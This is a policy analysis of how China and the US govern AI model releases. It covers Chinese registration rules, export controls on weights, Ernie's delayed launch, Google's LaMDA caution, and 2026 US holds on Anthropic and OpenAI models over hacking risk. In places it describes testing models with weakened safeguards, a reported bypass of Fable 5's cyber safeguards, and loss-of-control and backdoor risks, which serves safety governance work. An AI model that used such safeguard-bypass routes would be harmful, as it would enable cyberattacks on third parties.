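Article 2 of the Measures exempts companies, universities and other organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer can train a model of any capability, use it to write its own code and supply it for a factory's internal systems without registering a public service. The Measures also do not cover services that a Chinese company offers only to users abroad.

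The Measures don't mention model weights. A company that publishes them supplies a model rather than a service, so on the plain wording of Article 2 it doesn't have to register. If another company uses those weights to build a public chatbot in China, that company must register the chatbot. The same model can therefore be subject to strict rules in a Chinese app but not when an American runs it on their own computer.

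The standard includes a section on models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The provider must activate the service through an official channel, send security updates and keep a keyword filter on the device. These requirements depend on the provider staying in contact with the device, which it can't do when others download the weights and run them on their own machines.

The procedure is therefore strictest for releases that a developer can still correct, and it doesn't cover published weights, which nobody can recall. That design makes sense for controlling what the Chinese public reads, but it would be odd for preventing catastrophic misuse.

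### Hacking, weapons and loss of control

The 31 risks do not explicitly include hacking, weapons or an AI system that escapes human control, though some come close. A company could put a question about bomb-making under promotion of terrorism, and a model should refuse requests that obviously seek illegal content. But the test scores a model's written answers. To learn whether a model can hack, a tester would have to give it tools and a practice network and see how far it got.

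The standard's cybersecurity requirements cover attacks on the model. Providers must look for backdoors and watch for users who try to steal data or trick the model with malicious inputs. These measures don't protect others from a hacker who uses the model.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers more of the dangers that worry American developers. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, lists weapons knowledge and loss of human control as risks. Version 1.0 graded AI systems, and the new version also grades the risks themselves. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the risk grades range from low to extremely serious and depend on where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it has spread. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework isn't binding but could preview technical standards and possibly regulations, because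 the CAC guided the work and TC260, one of the two bodies that released it, writes many of China's AI standards.

TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, 2026, as 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reported. The framework's preface warns that AI is making cyberattacks more automated and that AI systems have begun to show signs of improving themselves. One of its five principles now includes preventing loss of control.

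In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's data and technology center, said that China still urgently needed regular professional tests for poisoned training data, backdoors in open-source components and weak guardrails. A major state-affiliated think tank had already tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. The think tank also acknowledged the danger of losing control of artificial general intelligence but gave it a medium-to-low priority because it thought this unlikely in the near term.

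### Humanlike services and the end of custom agents

The first major change of 2026 came on April 10, when the CAC and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, services that imitate human personalities and form relationships with their users. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes the final text as softer overall than the December 2025 draft but stricter on children. The rules took effect on July 15 and require platforms to verify minors' identities, review content rigorously and install systems to prevent addiction.

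On the same day, two of China's largest chatbots, ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, planned to shut down their custom agents, which are chatbots with a particular personality or purpose. *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to shut down personalized AI agents* (Ma and Zhang, 2026) reports that Doubao attributed the decision to a "product adjustment". Liu Dingding, an internet analyst, thought the companies wanted to prevent abuse and comply with the rules, but also to spend less on a product with limited commercial prospects.

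Because of the shared date, the new rules are the most likely trigger. But the rules regulate companions without banning them for adults, so the companies seem to have gone further than they had to. A platform with a huge number of custom agents has to police all of them, and officials were already enforcing older rules. In June, Shanghai's internet regulator announced the removal of more than 14,000 agents that broke the rules. Closing a product that earned little may have been cheaper than making it comply. In that case, the shutdown is better evidence of V, the value of the product to its developer, than of how much either company worries about harm.

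### Export controls and open weights

The second change could affect the weights that registration does not cover. On October 16, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology published draft export controls. The draft would add 40 technologies to China's existing list, 23 of them related to AI, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). China would ban the export of 14 and restrict the other 26, which companies could export if they complied with the rules. The bans would cover the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defense, critical infrastructure or core government work.

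The restrictions may also depend on a model's size and ability. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) gives a threshold of 2 trillion parameters, or certain leading capabilities, and lists Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as above that size. The figure needs confirmation because the article's text comes from Natural News, an unreliable American website. Parameter count would be a crude measure of danger if a smaller model can match much larger ones, as Z.ai says GLM-5.4 does.

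AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through programming interfaces. A customer in Brazil could therefore keep sending questions to a model on its developer's servers, but installing the same model on servers in Brazil might require a license.

The draft is less strict on open weights than it sounds. It offers automatic licenses for open-source releases, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV said that most AI technologies could still be exported freely. On October 22, the same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them for use abroad.

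DeepSeek's registration was probably not the one that chatbots need. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) reports that some technology transfers have required advance registration since October 16, when the longer list was still a draft. DeepSeek's models were already in use around the world, so the registration gave officials a record of the transfer and perhaps a chance to object. It doesn't show that anyone tested the models for dangerous capabilities.

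The ministries gave safety as one reason for the controls, citing concern about "misuse and abuse" of the technology (Chan, 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*). The controls were a draft, open for public comment until November 15, although the article's headline treats them as already in force. Protecting Chinese know-how from competitors is an equally plausible motive. The exemption for online access fits both motives, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and keep the weights secret. Automatic licenses for open releases fit neither motive well, because published weights are available to competitors and criminals alike. Beijing apparently values the worldwide spread of Chinese models enough to accept both risks, at least for most models.

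### Could registration stop a dangerous model?

The security company Recorded Future argued in 2025 that China's registration procedure slows only products for the public. The exemptions support this view, because a developer can use a model internally, train the next one and publish the weights while its chatbot waits for registration. Registration may delay income from the Chinese public, but it doesn't stop a developer from building a capable model or reaching users elsewhere.

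Others see the beginnings of a general gate that could hold back dangerous models, a view expressed in the title of Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026). China already has a regulator that can demand information about a model and suspend a service, and its companies are used to testing before launch. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped write Framework 3.0, described a system that combines companies' own assessments with third-party verification and spot checks by regulators. According to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*, Beijing may also introduce a "tiered governance" framework for the security risks of open-weight models.

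Recorded Future's reading describes the present rules better, but turning them into a general gate would take only a few changes, some of them easy. Officials could add hacking and biological weapons to the 31 risks by revising the technical standard, without changing the Measures. They would also have to change the scoring, because if biological weapons became another category with 20 of the 2,000 questions, a model that answered all 20 with full instructions could still pass with an average above 90 percent. A useful test would set a separate limit for each severe danger and measure what the model can do as well as what it writes.

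Covering open weights and internal use would be harder. The Measures apply to public services in mainland China, so officials would have to amend them or use another law. The export list could cover weights that leave the country, but only if officials examined dangerous models individually instead of licensing them automatically. Neither route would stop a company from using a dangerous model internally before release. Whether China builds such a gate also depends on whether its leaders want to slow their own companies. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* called the proposed controls "not the end of open weight", which suggests that the leaders don't want to slow these companies much yet.

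### Whose risk appetite do the rules show?

Even a company indifferent to harm would wait for registration. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that launching a chatbot now is worth 10 to its developer, and launching after registration is worth 8 because competitors gain ground in the meantime. The expected harm is 2 either way. Launching without registration also carries an expected penalty of 9, since officials would probably suspend the service, so launching now would leave the developer with only 1.

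| Developer | Launches now | Waits for registration |
|---|---|---|
| Gives harm full weight (a = 1) | 10 − 2 − 9 = −1 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Ignores harm (a = 0) | 10 − 0 − 9 = 1 | 8 − 0 = 8 |

Both developers wait, so an observer can't infer a from the delay, but can infer something about the state, which chose the penalty and accepted slower launches to prevent certain harms. Chinese officials have accepted slower launches to control political speech, but much less delay to prevent cyberattacks or the misuse of open weights. This suggests that they have a small risk appetite for political harm and a larger one for these other dangers.

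The capability confound may affect that comparison too. The agencies wrote the Measures in 2023, when a Chinese chatbot could embarrass the party but was unlikely to carry out a serious cyberattack. The think tank that gave loss of control a low priority did so because it considered the event unlikely, which is a judgment about p(c), not about how much harm to accept. If Beijing adds tests for hacking now that Chinese models are better at it, its risk appetite may not have changed.

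DeepSeek, Baidu, MiniMax and the cloud companies of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft the 2025 standard, so its pass marks may partly reflect what developers were willing to accept. A developer's own risk appetite is easier to see in the choices the rules leave open, such as whether to test for dangers outside the 31 risks, adopt an internal safety policy, as DeepSeek has done, or publish the weights of a model that is good at hacking.

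## Why did Chinese chatbots reach the public nine months after ChatGPT?

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022, and the first officially approved Chinese chatbots followed on August 31, 2023. Baidu, which had the leading Chinese competitor, spent roughly half of that gap waiting for government approval and most of the rest getting its chatbot ready. There is little sign that Baidu or any other Chinese company chose to delay its release.

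### From ChatGPT to the first approvals

Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in Beijing on March 16, 2023. Individuals needed an invitation code to try it, and companies could apply for access through Baidu's cloud service. On April 11, the CAC published draft rules for generative AI.

The draft was strict. *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, translated by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), required a company to submit a security assessment before it served the public, and required everything its model generated to be "true and accurate". It held the company responsible for that content as if the company had produced it. If the model generated something forbidden, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. The draft even seemed to cover research and development, although the original Chinese sentence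 can also be read as covering only products for the public.

The final rules, the Interim Measures, came out in July and were softer than the draft. They explicitly exempted research and internal use, and they asked companies to take effective steps to improve accuracy, where the draft had required accuracy itself. On August 30, about two weeks after the rules took effect, news broke that officials had approved a first group of services, and several opened the next day.

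Some accounts count eight organizations in the first approved batch and others eleven. *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models* (Fan, 2023) lists eight: Baidu, ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu, MiniMax, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The count of eleven adds Huawei, Tencent and the speech technology company iFlytek. According to Cheyenne Dong, a reporter at the technology site TechNode, those three were preparing to launch but were not among the eight with approval, so eight is the better figure.

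All eight were based in Beijing or Shanghai, while the other three were in Shenzhen and Hefei. Alibaba, based in Hangzhou, was not on the list either, though a source in its cloud division told Chinese media that the filing for its chatbot was complete and the chatbot was ready. Local offices review applications first, so the missing companies may just have been in cities whose offices were a little slower.

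### What Baidu released during the wait

Baidu gave businesses access to Ernie before the public. Yicai Global's *Baidu's Stock Slumps After Internet Firm Asks Users to Test ChatBot Ernie* reports that more than 650 businesses had joined what Baidu called Ernie's ecosystem by the March launch. Eleven days later, over 120,000 companies had applied to test the chatbot. Baidu had planned to livestream a product launch that day but instead held a closed meeting for its first business testers, according to Reuters' *China's Baidu reveals more capabilities of AI-powered chatbot Ernie*.

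By mid-May, Baidu was working with an online education company on an AI tutor, and large travel companies were testing Ernie to help their customer service staff. Baidu was also testing Ernie in its search engine, a document-sharing site and a separate app, and was adding the model to its maps and keyboard. These details come from Baidu's *BIDU Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), in which the company had every reason to make its progress sound impressive, but they describe an ordinary staged release. Some members of the public were already reading Ernie's answers months before August 31, though Baidu couldn't yet open the chatbot to everyone.

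The wait kept Baidu from collecting feedback from a mass of real users, which its chief executive, Robin Li, said at the public opening would help the company improve its model much faster. But Baidu wasn't losing Chinese users to ChatGPT, because OpenAI's chatbot was not available in mainland China. Its competitors were other Chinese companies, which also had to wait. Even among them, a short delay may not have mattered much. Alibaba missed the first batch, yet Fortune (2025) names it with ByteDance among the competitors that soon threatened Baidu's early lead.

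### Waiting for approval

The company statements support regulation as an explanation for the delay. On the May 16 call, Li told investors that Baidu had applied for approval and would release Ernie widely "once we get the green light". He said Baidu had to keep changing its plans because the requirements were not final. Free Malaysia Today's *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK*, a Reuters story, reports that Chinese companies had launched dozens of models but delayed public chatbots until Beijing had finished the rules and approved the products.

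The timing of the launches also fits this explanation. Baidu opened Ernie a day after the news of its approval. Within 12 hours it topped the free download chart in Apple's Chinese app store, and it passed one million users on the first day. No company can prepare a service for that many people overnight, so Baidu must have had Ernie ready and been waiting to release it.

However, the quick launches don't show how long Baidu had been ready. A company that finished its chatbot in March and one that finished on August 20 would both have launched on August 31.

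Baidu limited Ernie to invited users in March, before the draft rules existed. Older regulations may explain why, since the draft required companies to carry out the security assessment and algorithm filing under rules already in force for other internet services. Baidu had run its search engine for more than 20 years and would have known that officials expected to see a product like this before the whole country could use it.

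Part of the delay was probably due to work on the model. Li said Baidu had to make sure that Ernie would not hallucinate (state invented information as fact) on important and sensitive topics. This is hard because a language model picks its words by probability and can answer the same question differently each time. If a chatbot answered sensitive questions acceptably 99 percent of the time, it would still give 10,000 unacceptable answers to a million such questions. A company with a more controllable model might have satisfied officials sooner, so the model's weaknesses may have contributed to the regulatory delay.

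### How good was Ernie?

If Ernie was too weak to release, capability would explain the long delay. The March launch made it look weak. Li played a recorded video instead of giving a live demonstration. Semafor reported that Ernie answered questions about the science fiction novel *The Three-Body Problem* and solved a logic puzzle in the video. According to Fortune (2023), it also wrote a 600-word business newsletter and a poem. Baidu's shares fell by as much as 10 percent during the event and closed 6.4 percent down in Hong Kong.

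The share price is a poor measure of the model, though. Investors were reacting to a video, and OpenAI had raised their expectations by unveiling GPT-4 in the same week. Baidu also had a good reason to avoid surprises on stage. In February, Google's chatbot Bard had given a wrong answer in a demonstration, and the shares of Google's parent company, Alphabet, plunged. (Google had recorded that demonstration too, so a recording was no guarantee.)

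People who used Ernie are a better source. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Evolution of Digital Education (2023)* summarizes their early reports. They said Ernie resembled ChatGPT but made occasional mistakes and invented things, even in simple algebra. ChatGPT had similar faults when OpenAI released it, and OpenAI's Sam Altman warned users in December 2022 not to rely on it for anything important. Ernie's errors were therefore no bar to a public launch by the standard OpenAI had applied to ChatGPT.

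Baidu made much larger claims, reported in Fortune's *Baidu claims its Ernie AI chatbot is now as good as ChatGPT* (2023). *CS-Bench* (2024) is one independent check, which tested Ernie and GPT-4 on computer science questions in Chinese.

| Date and version | Baidu's claim | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023, launch version | Comparable to GPT-4 | Testers found it similar to ChatGPT, with errors in simple algebra |
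| June 2023, Ernie 3.5 | Better overall than ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, and better than GPT-4 at several Chinese tasks | Slightly below GPT-4 in *CS-Bench* |
| October 2023, Ernie 4.0 | "Not inferior in any respect" to GPT-4 | Above GPT-4 in *CS-Bench* |

Baidu's claim for the launch version looks exaggerated. Its later claims hold up better, but only in one subject and in Chinese. The researchers ran their test in 2024, and Baidu may have improved both models by then. For its June claim about Chinese, Baidu relied on a test by a state newspaper.

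Still, the relevant comparison for the delay is with the ChatGPT of November 2022, which ran on GPT-3.5. Ernie 3.5, which Baidu (2023) dates to May, was probably about as good or better. Poor quality can explain why Baidu had nothing to show in the winter, but it's a weak explanation for the delay over the summer.

### Did any company wait longer than it had to?

The clearest sign of caution would be a developer that had approval to release its chatbot but withheld it from the public anyway. The only possible case is the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023) cites a person familiar with the matter who said the academy had approval for its TaiChu service but had not introduced it. Fan, however, lists the academy among the organizations that opened their models on August 31. Even if Bloomberg's source was right, nobody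 reported a safety reason, and a state research institute has less to lose from a late launch than a company does.

Baidu was in a hurry to release Ernie, so it seems unlikely that it would have chosen five more months of testing. It invited some of its employees to try Ernie under confidentiality agreements only days before the March event, according to The Edge Singapore. At the event Li conceded that the product was not perfect but said Baidu was releasing it anyway "because there is market demand", as quoted in South China Morning Post's *Chinese search giant Baidu reports better-than-expected earnings and looks to the future*.

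But a government hold can conceal a company's own caution. Let R be the date on which a chatbot works well enough to open, W the date on which its developer is willing to open it, and A the date on which officials approve it. The chatbot opens on the latest of these:

launch = max(R, W, A).

For Baidu, A was the end of August. If its managers had privately wanted to keep testing until June, W would have been June and the launch date would have been the same. The quick launches therefore rule out only caution that lasted beyond August, but Li's remarks make a long private wait before then unlikely.

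### Google held back without a regulator

In the United States, Google had kept a chatbot from the public for much longer than Baidu did, although no government made it wait. Google engineer Daniel De Freitas started the chatbot, called Meena, as a side project, and Google described it in a 2020 research paper. Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the design behind modern language models, joined De Freitas, and the team renamed the system LaMDA.

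The team wanted at least a limited release. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Fox Business, reports that Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. They also feared for Google's reputation and for search advertising, which brought in most of Alphabet's revenue. De Freitas and Shazeer left in late 2021 to found their own chatbot company. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, said Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA in May 2022 but dropped the idea after his belief that LaMDA was sentient caused a controversy inside the company. Google later fired him.

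After ChatGPT came out that November, Google employees asked at a staff meeting in early December whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, replied that Google faced far more "reputational risk" than a small startup and had to move more conservatively, according to a CNBC report carried by Newsio (2022). He added that the technology wasn't ready for a broad release because it made things up.

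Google's position changed within weeks. Insurance Journal's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers, reports that management declared a "code red" in December and decided that the public might forgive flaws in products labeled as experiments. Google scored new products on their readiness for release. Jen Gennai, who led its AI governance, told reviewers that child safety still had to score 100 percent, but that 80 or 85 percent might be enough for fairness, where they would previously have expected 99.

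One Google employee who tested Bard called it a "pathological liar", and another found that its instructions for landing a plane would regularly lead to a crash. In February 2023, an employee called Bard "worse than useless" in an internal message and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 employees viewed the message. In March, Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation stating that Bard was not ready, and people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that she overruled it. Gennai said that the decision was not hers alone, and that she added risks to the team's list and sent it to senior leaders, who chose a limited launch with stronger guardrails. On March 21, *Try Bard and share your feedback* (Hsiao and Collins, 2023) announced that Google was starting to open access to Bard in the United States and Britain as an "early experiment".

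Google's leaders have since given slightly different reasons for the long wait. Co-founder Sergey Brin said in *Google Origins and AI Futures* (2025) that the company had invested too little and was "too scared to bring it to people because chatbots say dumb things". Chief executive Sundar Pichai said in 2025 that Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later if OpenAI had not gone first, according to NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too*. In Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026), he stressed safety and quality, and said that LaMDA had not had enough training on human feedback. A chief executive would rather say that his company waited for safety than that it missed a market, so Dean's 2022 statement deserves more weight. But Dean was also defending the company, and all three men said or implied that Google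 had worried about what its chatbot might say.

Bloomberg's investigation describes a change in Google's appetite for risk, but the change could equally have been in V, the value of a release. Before ChatGPT, releasing a chatbot mainly threatened Google's own search business. Afterwards, the greater threat was losing users to OpenAI and Microsoft. A company that gave harm the same weight throughout could therefore have held LaMDA back in 2021 and released Bard in 2023. The lower fairness score shows that Google knowingly accepted more expected harm, but for a much larger benefit.

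A damaged reputation would also hurt Google itself. Even a developer that didn't care about the public would want to avoid that, so much of Google's early caution is weak evidence of how it weighed harm to others.

The two search companies responded to ChatGPT at almost the same speed. Baidu released a chatbot to invited users 106 days after ChatGPT came out, and Google began opening Bard after 111 days. Google was then free to admit more people, while Baidu had to wait for approval, so the gap of more than five months between their public launches doesn't show that Baidu was more cautious.

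### Dividing up the nine months

Baidu opened Ernie to the public 274 days after ChatGPT launched. How much of that delay was due to the regulator depends on when Baidu would have opened Ernie if it had not needed approval. The earliest plausible date is March 16, because Baidu had no product before then. May 16 is a reasonable latest date, because Baidu had applied to launch by then.

| Date on which Baidu would have opened Ernie without a regulator | Getting ready | Waiting for approval |
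|---|---|---|
| March 16, 2023 | 106 days | 168 days |
| May 16, 2023 | 167 days | 107 days |

Regulation therefore accounts for about three and a half to five and a half of the nine months. The earlier date is probably too early, because Baidu might have struggled to serve the whole country in March. Li said in May that the company had since cut the cost of running Ernie by nearly 90 percent and could handle almost ten times as many requests. The later date could also be too early if Baidu expected a slow review and applied before it was ready. Without the review, an opening in April or early May seems most likely, which would make the regulator responsible for around half of the delay.

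Most of the other half of the delay was the time Baidu needed to build its chatbot, improve it and reduce its cost. Baidu already had a language model, Ernie 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but it still had to produce one that could hold a conversation. No part of the delay can be traced to deliberate caution by Baidu, though caution could account for a few weeks of the time before the company applied.

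These figures are for Baidu, which was ahead of most of its Chinese competitors. The regulator probably caused a smaller share of the delay at companies that started later. Tencent, for example, was still developing its own model in August 2023, so for most of the nine months it had no finished chatbot for officials to delay.

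## How does the US government hold back a model for cybersecurity testing?

The US government has no licensing system for AI models, but officials test many of them before release with the developers' consent. In June 2026 the government went further, ordering Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models already in use and asking OpenAI to offer a new model, GPT-5.6, only to approved customers at first. OpenAI agreed, and released the model to the public 13 days after the first approved customers got it.

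### Who tests the models

The main testing unit is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new role in June 2025, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

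CAISI has testing agreements with five developers. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and MeriTalk reports that it later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on May 5, 2026. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The number of models held back for testing could be lower, because CAISI also assesses models after release and may have tested some more than once.

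According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the tests focus on hacking, biological risks and chemical weapons. Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with weakened safeguards or none, because if a model refuses to attack a practice network, the tester learns that the safeguard worked but not what the model could do once someone got around it. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems.

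Agreeing to a test doesn't commit a developer to holding back a model. NIST presents the results as a basis for voluntary improvements and mentions no power to delay a release. For example, CAISI had already evaluated GPT-5.5's hacking ability, according to OpenAI's report on the model, and OpenAI released it in April without any known request to hold it back.

### The executive order of June 2

Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos, which the company restricted in April because of the model's hacking ability, prompted the administration to speed up its work on AI policy. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

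The order applies to any "covered frontier model", meaning one whose hacking ability exceeds a threshold. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be covered. The order gave three departments 60 days, until August 1, to develop classified tests and set the threshold. The departments are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA). The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the White House's National Cyber Director and other officials. CAISI has no role of its own in the order, although the three departments must consult NIST.

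A developer can ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, then work with them to choose the "trusted partners" who will use the model early. All of this is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in this part authorizes a mandatory license or approval for releasing a model.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the model's release to trusted partners. The public gets the model later, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have it to themselves. News reports often describe the 30 days instead as a review before public release, as *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) does.

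The review period was the main change from an earlier draft, which allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) states that Trump was due to sign that draft on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the concern as a loss of American competitiveness.

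The length matters because early access lets defenders find and repair flaws in their own software before attackers can use the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders fix 5 percent of the remaining flaws each day. After t days, a share of 0.95ᵗ is left:

| Days of early access | Flaws still open |
|---|---|
| 14 | 49% |
| 30 | 21% |
| 90 | 1% |

In this example, cutting the period from 90 days to 30 leaves about twenty times as many flaws unfixed when the model comes out. Real defenders would probably fix the worst flaws first, so the shorter period may reduce safety less than the table suggests. The developer also loses sales with every extra day, and defenders who aren't among the chosen partners wait longer for the model.

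### Can the government compel a review?

A month before the order, *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) argued that the president probably had no legal authority to make developers submit their models for review. The strongest candidate was the Defense Production Act of 1950, which Biden had used in a 2023 order to require AI testing (Trump rescinded it in 2025). Congress passed the act to help the government obtain strategic goods in an emergency. It lets the president put defense contracts ahead of other orders and subsidize the production of critical materials. It also lets officials collect information from companies, usually to find weak points in supply chains. Ball and Frazier thought that none of these powers fitted the compulsory disclosure of a commercial AI model. They also dismissed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act, because using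 them would require interpretations that courts would likely reject.

Under one proposal, developers would voluntarily let CAISI test a model two or three weeks before release. If CAISI found that the model endangered important systems, it would tell CISA, which could use an emergency fund to help hospitals, local governments and others prepare. The government would not need the power to stop the developer from releasing the model.

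Ball and Frazier gave two reasons a company would agree to voluntary federal testing. No company wants it reported that it skipped a federal test shortly before criminals used its model in a wave of attacks, and cooperation is the best way to avoid a compulsory system. Both reasons concern the company's own interests, so even a developer that cared nothing about the victims might agree.

### The order to Anthropic

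On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the executive order, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Ball and Frazier had not discussed this power. Anthropic had released Fable 5 on June 9, with the same underlying capabilities as the restricted Mythos 5 but more safeguards. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

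Officials feared that users could get around Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS News that Amazon had found the problem. He said this was the first known time the government had in effect told a leading AI company to shut off its models because they weren't safe for the public.

Anthropic replied that the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws. It said the flaws Fable found were minor and already known, and that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them too. The company had also spent weeks before the launch testing the safeguards with the US government and others, but this didn't protect it from a hold afterwards. Anthropic had a reason to play down the problem, and the government didn't publish its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which side was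 right.

Ball and Frazier's legal argument may still be correct, since an export control is different from a compulsory review. But in practice the government could make a model almost impossible to sell, even without the power to license it. Anthropic complied with the order, so it is unknown whether a court would have upheld it.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. They had lasted 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* reports that Fable returned on July 1 with the weakness in its safeguards addressed. Anthropic promised to give the government access to future frontier models before release. It also proposed working with Amazon,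 Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating how serious a safeguard bypass is.

The order may also have had political motives. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after the company refused to let it use the models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. But two weeks after the order, the government restricted an OpenAI model, which makes a grudge against Anthropic a less convincing explanation.

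### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month before its launch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the model at the White House in early June. Two White House offices, one led by the National Cyber Director and the other responsible for science and technology policy, asked OpenAI to limit the release. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

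On June 24 Altman told employees that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). The preview began on June 26 with about 20 companies. OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and received feedback. OpenAI executives said they couldn't share details of how the White House reached its decisions, according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The restriction covered all three versions of the model, including the cheapest.

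The administration cleared the model on July 7, after CAISI ran more tests and OpenAI met with officials, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). The public got access on July 9, 13 days after the preview began. The government may not have caused all of that delay. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release anyway, though it hadn't expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

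In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI attributed the limited preview to the government's request and objected to making such a process the norm, arguing that it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including defenders. OpenAI also gave its own reason for a phased release, which was that no benchmark can capture every way someone might use a model or combine it with other tools.

The government hasn't published what it found, so the public evidence comes from OpenAI. The company treated all three versions as "High" capability in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk, a level that calls for strong safeguards under its safety framework. In tests on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox, the strongest version, Sol, found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but didn't assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol was below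 "Critical", the framework's more dangerous level, for hacking. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April, while producing about a third as much text.

It is unclear whether the extra testing made the model safer. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that OpenAI had made "many changes" after talks with the administration and calling the government's technical abilities "impressive", but he had good reason to be polite about officials who would review his next model. The report that OpenAI published with the public release mentions more than 700,000 hours of chip time spent searching automatically for ways around the safeguards. The company had already announced that figure on June 26, so the search must have come before the hold.

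The two government holds differed in several ways:

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Government's action | Export control order | Request from two White House offices |
| Timing | Three days after Fable's release | Before release |
| Who had access | Nobody at first, then more than 100 US companies and agencies (Mythos only) | About 20 approved companies at first |
| Length | 18 days | 13 days |

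Meta and SpaceXAI also released updated models the week GPT-5.6 reached the public. Axios describes both companies as trying to catch up with the leaders. If neither had to wait for the government, that was probably because officials worried most about the strongest models. Differences between American companies can therefore also reflect how capable their models are rather than how much risk they accept.

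### Secret tests and a secret framework

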